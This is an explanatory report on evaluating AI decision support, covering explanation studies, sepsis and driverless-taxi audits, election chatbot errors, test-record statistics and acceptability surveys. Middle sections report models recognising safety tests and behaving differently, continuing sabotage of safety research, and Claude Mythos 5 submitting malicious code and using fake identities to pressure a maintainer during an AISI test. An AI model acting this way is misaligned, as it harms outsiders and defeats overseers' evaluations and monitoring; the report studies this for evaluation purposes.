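*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), a meta-analysis of 33 studies of classification tasks, shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. People with AI and explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. They outperformed people with AI alone by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), enough to move an average participant to about the 54th percentile.

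Even that small gain may be an overestimate. It was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it listed important features, showed similar cases or described what would have changed the answer.

### Equal accuracy, different reliance

Average accuracy can hide how an explanation affects people's judgement. Suppose two groups of nurses each review 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a system, 80 of which are correct. Rejecting a wrong recommendation gives the right answer, and rejecting a correct one gives the wrong answer.

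| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 78 of 80 | 70 of 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 2 | 10 |
| Right answers spoiled | 2 | 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 80 | 80 |

Both groups make 80 correct decisions, but the first accepts nearly twice as many of the system's errors. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance. The second group more often rejects correct advice, which is called underreliance. If the system's errors share a cause, such as a fault in how it handles infants, the first group will accept nearly all of them.

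The difference also shows when the system changes. If an update made it right in only 70 cases and the nurses accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, the first group would make about 71 correct decisions and the second 76. If the update instead made it right in 90 cases, the first group would make 89 correct decisions and the second 84.

Experiments have found that people can rely on AI too little or too much. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes one in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then saw the verdict of an AI that was 86% accurate. When they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Their final answers were 53.9% accurate, no better than the 55.5% accuracy of people without AI. In another experiment, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates, and those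 with an 85% accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75% accurate one. An employer who chose the more accurate system would have ended up with worse decisions.

In the hotel experiment, people gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Studies differ in whether they do this, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) note in *Not All Trust is the Same*. Asking first lets researchers see when advice changes someone's mind, but people may also cling to the answer they gave. A test should therefore show the AI's answer at the point when staff would see it in their work.

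Explanations have sometimes helped people rely on AI more appropriately. Buijsman cites two studies in which people accepted fewer errors and performed better overall when given explanations designed to make the AI's answer easier to check. In a third study, people solved puzzles with a chatbot that gave answers with or without explanations. Those who got no explanations relied on the chatbot more, and continued to do so after it became less accurate. A dosing assistant could make its answer easier to check by displaying the body weight it used, which a nurse can compare with the scales in seconds.

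The medical evidence is mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, reports that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments and improved diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. Some of the improvement may come from the AI itself. In one example from the review, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with an AI system that included explanations, but this comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* finds that explanations often increased trust in accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, which is the desired effect, but occasionally led clinicians to accept more wrong advice.

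### The case for requiring explanations

People might be owed explanations even if explanations do little for accuracy. Buijsman gives two kinds of argument for this view. The first concerns outcomes over a longer period than most experiments cover. Organisations improve by learning why decisions went wrong, and people who dispute a decision need to know the reasoning behind it. For example, a claimant may agree with an insurer on all the facts and still object to how the insurer weighed them.

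The second kind of argument applies even if outcomes stay the same. Buijsman draws on philosophers who hold that people need to know the reasons for decisions so they can argue their case, plan their lives around the rules that govern them, and keep a check on those with power over them. A tenant who is refused social housing without a reason loses the means to do all three, even if the refusal was correct.

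The main reply is that proven performance can be enough. The philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have often used treatments without understanding why they work. If doctors chose a less accurate system because it was easier to explain, some patients' diseases would go undetected. Durán and Jongsma also defend opaque systems if they are reliable, which requires sound design and expert knowledge as well as accuracy. A program that rates criminality from faces would fail this test whatever its score, because experts have no reason to think faces indicate criminality. Doshi-Velez and Kim likewise accept that a system needs no explanation if its errors have no serious consequences or if people have studied and validated it thoroughly in real use.

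London's reply is persuasive for diagnosis, since good reasons do little to help a patient whose cancer the doctors missed. But regulators approve medicines based on trials that measure patient outcomes, so the comparison with medicines supports opaque AI systems only when they have similar evidence, which a benchmark score does not provide. The comparison is also weaker for loans, benefits and housing. A benefits decision, unlike a drug, is a judgement about a person, and it can rest on a mistake that only the claimant would notice.

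Buijsman concedes that the first kind of argument does not count against an opaque system that leads to better decisions. He also accepts that current methods rarely explain AI outputs well enough, so strictly requiring such explanations would rule out AI in high-risk settings. He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision instead of the AI's output. For example, an insurer can let a system approve straightforward claims and send the rest to employees, who decide without AI advice and can give their own reasons for a refusal.

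This arrangement preserves the right to be given reasons for a refusal, but it leaves some of the system's influence unexplained. Claimants whose cases go to an employee may wait weeks longer because of a score that nobody can explain. Whether that is acceptable depends on the length of the wait and on what claimants think of the arrangement, including how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation.

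### Tests that could inform a decision

The right test depends on who needs the explanation. A clinic that wants its nurses to catch errors should randomly assign them to use the system with or without explanations, include cases where the system is known to be wrong, and count separately how many right and wrong answers the nurses accept. This is much cheaper than a trial that measures patients' health. By the sample-size formula used above for treatment failures, detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of wrong answers accepted takes about 200 wrong answers per group, or 1,000 cases per group if the system errs in one case out of five. The test would need somewhat more cases than this because each nurse reviews many of them.

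To test whether explanations help people contest decisions, a housing office could give volunteers sample refusals, some with a planted mistake such as a wrong income or a misapplied rule, and record how many volunteers find the mistake and get the decision corrected. The explanations must be faithful to how the decision was made, because an explanation that gives the wrong reason leads people to dispute the wrong thing.

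An auditor who plans to monitor a model's written reasoning can run hint experiments on the version in use, with hints that resemble the pressures of the job, and have more than one grader mark the results. Automatic fidelity measures help reject explanation methods that cannot even predict the model's behaviour. Users' ratings of their own trust or understanding are poor evidence for any of these purposes, since Hong and Roth's volunteers became much more confident while their predictions hardly improved.

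## Audits, incidents and monitoring of deployed systems

After an organisation adopts an AI system, outsiders can compare the system's output with what happened to the people it affected. This evidence arrives late, but it comes from real patients, passengers and voters.

### Outside checks of a sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, sells a model that estimates each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the risk is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. Health systems commonly introduce such tools without checking them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*.

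In 2021, Wong and co-authors tested the model on records from 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They found an AUC of only 0.63, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes this result among cases where good scores did not lead to good results. The table converts the Michigan figures to a rate per 1,000 hospital stays.

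| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Number |
|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 66 |
| Patients with sepsis and no alert | 44 |
| Patients with an alert | 181 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis | 22 |
| Patients with an alert who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time | 5 |

The last row is the closest measure of the model's possible benefit, because an alert adds little if doctors are already treating the patient. Only about 1 in 40 alerts was for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late.

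Epic replied that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. Lowering the alert threshold catches more cases but also produces more false alarms, and with an AUC of 0.63, no threshold can catch most cases while keeping false alarms low.

Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. A hospital could not have predicted the model's performance on its own patients from Epic's figure or Michigan's.

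Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, this version is trained on each hospital's own data, whereas the first used the same weights everywhere. The multicentre study covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a large improvement on the first version's results, but the studies differ in patients and methods, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

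Staff still got many false alarms from the new version because sepsis is uncommon. If 20 of 1,000 inpatients have it, a model that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others raises 16 correct alerts and 98 false ones. The researchers advise each hospital to validate the model locally and find ways to silence unhelpful alerts.

### Driverless taxis and human drivers

Some deployed systems have a good record. In 2025, Kusano and co-authors, most of whom worked for the driverless taxi company Waymo, studied the 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver by the end of January 2025. They compared the cars' crash rate with estimates for human drivers on similar roads in the same areas. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that injured someone, set off an airbag or caused a serious injury. Injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections were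 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent than for human drivers.

The researchers counted the injuries, so nobody has to infer from a simulator score how often the cars will hurt people.

People can still dispute the comparison. Waymo has to report its crashes to the US road safety regulator, but human drivers don't report many minor crashes to the police, so researchers have to estimate the human crash rate. The human average also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city choosing between taxi services might prefer a comparison with sober professional drivers, which would probably show a smaller advantage for Waymo. Waymo drove these miles in a few cities with little snow, so the result may not apply to winter driving in Minneapolis.

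The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. The US average is roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had about 0.7 deaths over the distance in the study. A count of zero or one would therefore have been little evidence of whether the vehicles studied were safer than human drivers.

### Chatbots on how to vote

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a nonprofit's audit of seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, before the US midterm elections of November 2026. Researchers asked the products common questions taken word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote included a factual claim that was wrong or outdated. The researchers judged that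 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

The average combines products with very different error rates. About a third of Claude's answers on how to vote contained wrong or outdated facts, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Across all the audit's questions, including those about candidates, Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors.

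In Spanish, 32% of voting questions led to a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A company could reduce its products' false statements by having them refuse more questions, so an audit should count both. A referral to the election office may be the best answer to some questions, but Spanish speakers would still get less help than English speakers.

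Other audits produced higher figures. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) described a review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides that found error rates of up to 48% on basic information. These results can all be correct. An answer that gives the right date but omits the need for identification counts as a failure only if the auditor penalises incomplete answers, and a long guide has more room for mistakes than a short reply.

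An audit's results also depend on how the auditors access the model, since a developer interface can give different answers from the chat product that voters use. The questions covered 63 closely contested races, so the percentages may not hold for the whole country. The audit still reveals problems that a fixed benchmark would probably miss, because states change their voting rules and an answer that was right when the answer key was written may be wrong by October.

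### What a clean test record can rule out

Audits are good at finding common errors, but some failures are too serious to tolerate even if they are rare. Developers often test for these failures and find none, which is more reassuring the more tests they run.

If a system fails with probability *p* on each use, and *n* tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

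*p* = 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the upper end of a 95% confidence bound, and the true rate may be much lower.

| Independent tests without a failure | Failures per million uses that the tests cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

A thousand tests without a failure may be enough for a tool that a small clinic uses twice a day, but for a chatbot that answers 10 million health questions a day, the same record is compatible with 30,000 failures daily. Deaths in driverless taxis are hard to study because, by the same formula, even a company with no deaths would need 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than 1.2 per 100 million miles.

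The tests have to be independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 50 dangerous requests and words each one 20 different ways. If the model treats every version of a request alike, the 1,000 tests count as only 50, and the bound rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

The tests also have to resemble real use. Suppose 2% of users' conversations are unlike anything in the tests, perhaps because they last for weeks or mix two languages. The tests provide no information about these conversations, so the system could fail in all of them. The upper bound on the failure rate across all conversations would then be about 2.3%, and running more of the same tests could not bring it below 2%.

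### Models that recognise a test

A realistic-looking test does not reflect real use if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found its newer models can often tell the difference. Inconsistent data or unrealistic replies from simulated tools can reveal that a scenario is a test.

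The effect on a clean record can be large. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises, and suppose it never fails in those. If *p* is its failure rate in situations it takes for real, evaluators will see failures in only (1 − *a*)*p* of their tests. After *n* clean tests, the bound on *p* is therefore

3 / (*n*(1 − *a*)).

A model that passes all 1,000 tests but recognises 90% of them as tests could still fail in up to 3% of the situations it takes for real, ten times the 0.3% bound that would apply if it recognised none. Evaluators rarely know what share of the tests a model recognises, since it may recognise a test without mentioning it. If it recognises every test, its clean record provides no evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

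In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether models would continue an already started attempt to sabotage safety research. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution in interpreting its results, partly because models increasingly recognise evaluations and its tests covered only some kinds of misbehaviour.

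### An incident during a safety test

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real situation as a test. In July 2026, AISI asked models to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had given them access to the real internet, and some took actions there that affected people outside the test. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

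AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs and states that investigators found no resulting harm. Nine of the 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. The tenth was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against cyberattacks, so these figures are not failure rates for the products that customers use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. That mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs where the model had the information it needed.

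The clean runs offer limited reassurance too. Five other models took no unsanctioned actions in a combined 44 runs. Even if those models were all alike and the runs independent, the upper bound on their failure rate would be about 7%. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

AISI could not be certain when Mythos 5 understood that its actions were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated this by recreating the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

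An evaluator using a safety benchmark that consists only of questions could have given Mythos 5 a good score, because the model would often have answered correctly when asked whether the attack was harmful. Its answers to such questions did not reliably predict what it did when it had a task to complete.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat a model's attack on people as important evidence of a failure, even when its reasoning mentions a simulation. One could object that attacking people the model believes to be imaginary reveals little about how it would treat real ones. The advice is still sensible, because the model had bad reasons for believing in the simulation, and an agent working for a company could apply the same reasoning to the company's customers.

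Four earlier incidents support this concern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 in AISI's simulations, but they more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the lower attack rate.

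Attack rates alone cannot settle this disagreement. Suppose an older model attacks in 20% of simulations and a newer one in 5%. Better training could have made the newer model a quarter as likely to attack. Or the newer model could recognise three quarters of the simulations as tests and behave well in those, but attack in 20% of the rest, the same rate as the older model. Evaluators could limit the comparison to simulations where neither model mentions a test, but they would miss cases where a model recognises a test without saying so.

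Newer models do not always behave better than older ones, even in tests. In another set of simulations, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than OpenAI's previous models.

### A collection of 28 failures

Individual audits and incidents do not show how often high-scoring systems disappoint. Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases from education, software, healthcare and law in which, they argue, a system did well on a convenient measure but did not give people what they needed.

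| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example from the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy displacement | A convenient measure replaces the quality that matters | An algorithm used patients' healthcare costs as a measure of their medical needs. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients |
| Temporal collapse | People mistake a short-term result for a lasting one | Mental-health chatbots reduced symptoms over two or three weeks, but the evidence of longer benefits is weak |
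| Distributional concealment | A good average hides failures for some people or places | A tenant-screening score allegedly ignored the value of housing vouchers and was lower for Black and Hispanic applicants. The company, SafeRent, denied wrongdoing |

The three types make a useful checklist. A housing office could ask whether its model's target is actually need, whether the result will last beyond a short trial, and which applicants do worse than the average suggests. One system can fail in several ways. Mondal and Bhardwaj also list the healthcare algorithm under distributional concealment because its effects fell on one group of patients.

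The cases vary in quality, however. Mondal and Bhardwaj give no rule for choosing them, and they give the total as 28, 25 and 24 in different parts of the paper. Some cases are not failures of a deployed AI system. In one, they infer from research on memory that AI-written summaries could weaken learning, and another concerns false alarms from heart monitors in intensive care. They describe the AUC of Epic's sepsis model in the outside test as "high or reasonable", although it was 0.63, which is poor. That model is also one of eight cases they do not assign to any of the three types.

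Even a flawless collection of failures cannot provide a failure rate, because it leaves out the successes. Twenty-eight failures would be 70% of 40 high-scoring systems but 0.3% of 10,000.

A collection of high-scoring systems that failed also cannot show that scores are uninformative. In a hypothetical market where 28 of 200 high-scoring systems and 120 of 200 low-scoring systems fail, every case in the collection would involve a high score. The scores would still help a buyer, because high-scoring systems would fail 14% of the time and low-scoring ones 60%.

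Mondal and Bhardwaj conclude that for systems with serious consequences, a good benchmark score is necessary but not sufficient evidence of usefulness. Their better cases support "not sufficient", since one well-documented counterexample shows that a high score doesn't guarantee usefulness. But the collection includes no low-scoring systems that might have worked well, so it can't show that a good score is necessary. Support for their claim that the gap between scores and usefulness is "systematic" would require a sample of deployed systems that researchers chose before they knew the outcomes.

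### What incident reports and monitoring miss

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database have a similar limitation because they rely heavily on news reports. They can alert a buyer to a kind of failure that nobody had thought to test for. But they seldom record how often people used a system without trouble, so the number of entries cannot show which product is safer. A chatbot with 50 incidents in a billion conversations has a far lower incident rate than one with 5 in a million. The number of reports can also rise because journalists become more interested in AI, even if the systems stay the same.

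Some harms are never reported as incidents because the people affected cannot see them. A Black patient whom the healthcare algorithm passed over would not have known that White patients with the same score were typically less ill. An organisation that relied on complaints would probably have missed this pattern, which researchers found by comparing scores and illnesses across many patients. Correcting it would have raised Black patients' share of places in an extra-care programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

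An organisation's own monitoring can catch problems that outsiders never hear about, if it is designed to do so. AISI's agents took their unsanctioned actions between 25 and 28 July. Its general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

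Searching old records can also miss incidents. Anthropic found three of its four incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 but came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others that were similar or worse.

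Finding all four again is encouraging but weak evidence that the search misses few incidents. A method that detects only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). All four cases also came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the search might do worse on other kinds of incidents.

Monitoring may become harder because AISI's pre-release tests suggest that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Developers often have one AI agent review another's actions and written reasoning, but this review can miss a problem if the reasoning leaves out what influenced the action.

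An organisation can estimate how many errors its monitoring misses by comparing two independent sources. Suppose a hospital's software detects 40 serious errors by an AI tool in a year and staff report 30, with 12 errors on both lists. Staff reported 30% of the errors that the software detected (12 out of 40). If they reported the same share of all errors, there were about 100 (30/0.3). The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 errors were on neither. These estimates are probably too low if the software and staff tend to detect the same conspicuous errors.

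Mondal and Bhardwaj point out that monitoring detects harm only after a system is in use, and that it may not reveal the cause. If patients with sepsis go untreated, the model may have missed them, nurses may have ignored its alerts, or the alerts may have gone to a ward that was short of staff. A hospital that records when each alert appeared and what staff did next is more likely to identify which of these happened.

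Monitoring also has to cover cases where the system raised no alarm. The clinic that sorts messages by urgency would never find its missed emergencies by reviewing only the messages marked urgent, so nurses would have to reread a random sample of those marked routine. System A, which missed 20 of 50 emergencies in the invented test, marked 890 messages as routine, so nurses would need to reread about 130 to have a 95% chance of finding a missed emergency. System B missed 2 emergencies among the 854 messages it marked routine, so they would need to reread about 1,300. If they reread 100 messages a week, they would probably find an emergency that System A missed within two weeks, while System B's rarer failures could stay hidden for three months.

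## Surveys, choice experiments and citizens' juries on acceptability

Monitoring can show how often a system fails, but not whether the people affected would accept those failures. A lower error rate might win them over, or they might object to something it wouldn't change, such as a machine making the decision at all. Researchers have studied acceptability with opinion polls, citizens' juries and experiments in which people choose between hypothetical systems.

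### Opinions about AI and about its uses

Americans are wary of AI in general. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 US adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the wording. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer.

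A hospital cannot learn from such polls whether its patients would accept a particular system, because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may still want it to check their scans. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025), 197 people judged whether developers should build certain systems. The average answers imply that about 93% supported an AI that plans healthy meals, 83% an AI for IT support, 52% an AI lawyer and 38% an AI primary school teacher. About 63% thought developers should build an AI telemarketer, but only 46% would use one.

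Better performance could change some of these judgements. When participants said what would change their minds, 53% of their answers mentioned how well the system worked. But about 30% of the answers about the AI teacher appealed to a rule, such as "teaching needs a human touch". A higher score on a teaching benchmark would not resolve that objection.

### Accuracy against explanation

Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. In the first few, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that an AI could explain its decisions "even if it performs accurately". The typical rating was 5 for an AI that reviews parole cases and 2 for one that organises photos. In representative samples from the two countries, the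 average rating across all uses was about 3.7, and ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes than for low-stakes uses.

The researchers then asked 261 people to rate the importance of explanations from systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The ratings fell slightly as accuracy rose, but the average was at least 3.72 at every level, so participants still wanted explanations from the most accurate system.

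In two further studies, with 112 and 1,344 people, participants moved a slider between a "completely accurate" AI that could explain nothing and a "completely explainable" one that was not accurate at all. On average they favoured accuracy, and their preference was stronger when the stakes were high and when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines during a shortage.

Higher stakes made people value explanations more, but also made them more willing to trade explanations for accuracy. These attitudes are compatible, since a patient may want reasons for a cancer diagnosis more than for a film recommendation, and care even more that the diagnosis is right.

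The preference for accuracy was modest. Based on the reported statistics, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle of the slider, so many answers probably favoured explanation. The effect of high stakes was smaller, at 0.12 standard deviations in the first of these studies and 0.06 in the second. The slider may have biased answers towards accuracy, because the system at its explainable end would be useless. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of accuracy, which stressed mistakes, could have done the same.

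### Two citizens' juries

Most people who move such a slider have thought about the question for a few minutes, while members of a citizens' jury have days to consider it. In February 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, and a patient safety research centre commissioned two juries, in Manchester and Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results. The organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and paid each juror £500.

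Each jury of 18 met for five days and heard experts on AI and the law, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. The jurors then discussed four scenarios and voted on which of three systems an organisation should use. ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report* (2019) gives the accuracy figures that jurors saw. The table shows the combined votes.

| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
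|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Offering offenders rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In the healthcare scenarios, jurors wanted a quick and correct answer and thought explanations could come later. They also doubted that patients could do much with an explanation, since patients could not change the underlying medical facts. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know what order the balls came up in.

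A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to improve the next application. Jurors also gave less weight to accuracy in recruitment because they did not believe there was necessarily one best person for a job. In the criminal justice scenario, they wanted explanations to show that the decision was unbiased and to help offenders understand what they had to change. Some doubted that AI could judge a person's potential to reoffend at all, while others thought it could remove the bias of individual police officers.

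Jurors largely held AI to the same standard as people when it came to explaining decisions. Most thought explanations mattered less where a human decision-maker would not normally give one. Only one juror wanted AI to explain its decisions in those cases, and none thought it should have to do so in every context.

The scenario's own figures help to assess the vote on strokes. Out of 1,000 patients, the fully explained system would misdiagnose 250 and the unexplained one 50. Suppose the explanations let doctors correct a share *q* of the first system's errors, and nobody corrected any of the second's. The two would leave equally many patients misdiagnosed if

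250(1 − *q*) = 50,

which gives *q* = 80%. Experiments on explanations provide little reason to expect such a large correction, so the jurors' preference was sensible if the accuracy figures were right. The calculation is less relevant to job applicants, who can learn from the reason for a rejection even if the rejection was correct.

### How far the juries' votes can be trusted

According to HeRC's project page, *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, jurors began with worries about unemployment, hacking and robots taking over, but came to see benefits too over five days of evidence. Before the juries met, 23 of the 36 jurors said they were uncomfortable with fully automating more decisions, yet large majorities then chose the unexplained system for both healthcare uses. This does not show that they had overcome their discomfort, because all three options were AI systems.

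The choice of witnesses may explain part of the difference in votes between the scenarios. In the healthcare scenarios, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the others, they heard from recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, but not from a rejected applicant or an offender.

The ICO also acknowledges that the questions may have led jurors to think of the majority of people, who receive a correct decision. Some attendees at a later meeting with people from industry doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if asked to imagine receiving a wrong diagnosis.

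With only 36 jurors, small differences mean little. Even if the jurors had been a random sample who voted independently, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 71% to 94% for the 86% who chose the unexplained stroke system, and about 27% to 58% for the 42% who chose the fully explained system in criminal justice. Jurors in each city also discussed the scenarios together, which makes the uncertainty larger. The Manchester jury split evenly between the three recruitment systems, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose the middle one. The preference for accuracy in healthcare is therefore much better supported than any exact ranking in recruitment.

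### A choice experiment on hiring

*Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) reports an experiment at the London School of Economics in which 1,919 US job seekers compared eight pairs of hiring systems. For each pair, they chose the system they would prefer to be evaluated by and rated how acceptable each was.

The systems varied in six ways: who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants was wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether there was an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal or an independent bias audit. Applicants could use the opt-out to ask for a human evaluation from the start, and the appeal to have a human review a rejection.

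The researchers set each feature at random, so systems with and without an appeal were otherwise alike on average. Participants chose 57.9% of the systems with an appeal and 42.3% of those without, so the appeal raised the probability of being chosen by 15.6 percentage points.

| Change to the system | Average change in the probability that applicants choose it |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
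| AI screens first and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| Appeal | +0.156 |
| Opt-out | +0.129 |
| Explanation | +0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | +0.068 |

Better performance clearly made a system more attractive, but how it reached decisions also mattered. The two kinds of human involvement raised the probability by 0.272 on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the effect of cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Participants' acceptability ratings followed a similar order.

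Earlier workshops suggest why people want a human to decide. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) reports discussions with 60 people in Finland, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants thought AI could apply rigid criteria well but was largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements. They valued the ability to go beyond formal criteria, which the paper calls negotiability. For instance, an applicant who spent three years caring for a parent might hope that a person would overlook the gap in their employment.

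The bias audit had the smallest effect, although New York City's law on hiring tools requires one. The law also requires employers to tell applicants how to request an alternative process, but Wang and colleagues note that employers do not have to provide it. The audit's modest effect on choices suggests that applicants would not see it as a replacement for an appeal. An audit could still be important, because it may find unfair treatment that no single applicant could detect.

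### Predicting a choice between two systems

One pair that participants saw shows how the effects combine. Both systems offered an opt-out and an appeal, and neither had a bias audit.

| Feature | Machine-only system | Human-decided system | Effect in favour of the human-decided system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | AI alone | AI suggests, human decides | +0.287 |
| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 10% | 30% | −0.285 |
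| Explanation | None | Meaningful | +0.128 |

If two systems were identical, each would get half the choices. Under a linear model, in which the effects simply add up, the predicted share choosing the human-decided system is

0.5 + 0.287 − 0.285 + 0.128 = 0.63.

So about 63% of applicants would choose it, even though it wrongly rejects three times as many qualified people. If it also gave no explanation, the predicted split would be almost even.

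Adding the effects of individual features gives reasonable predictions only when the two systems are fairly well matched. If one system had every favoured feature and the other had none, the sum would predict that 155% of applicants choose the first.

These average effects also do not show what trade-offs individual applicants would accept. Human involvement and a 20-point cut in errors had similar effects, but a typical applicant might not accept 20 points more error in return for a human decision. Some applicants may insist on a human whatever the error rate, while others consider only the errors. The average effects could then be similar even if no applicant was indifferent between the two changes.

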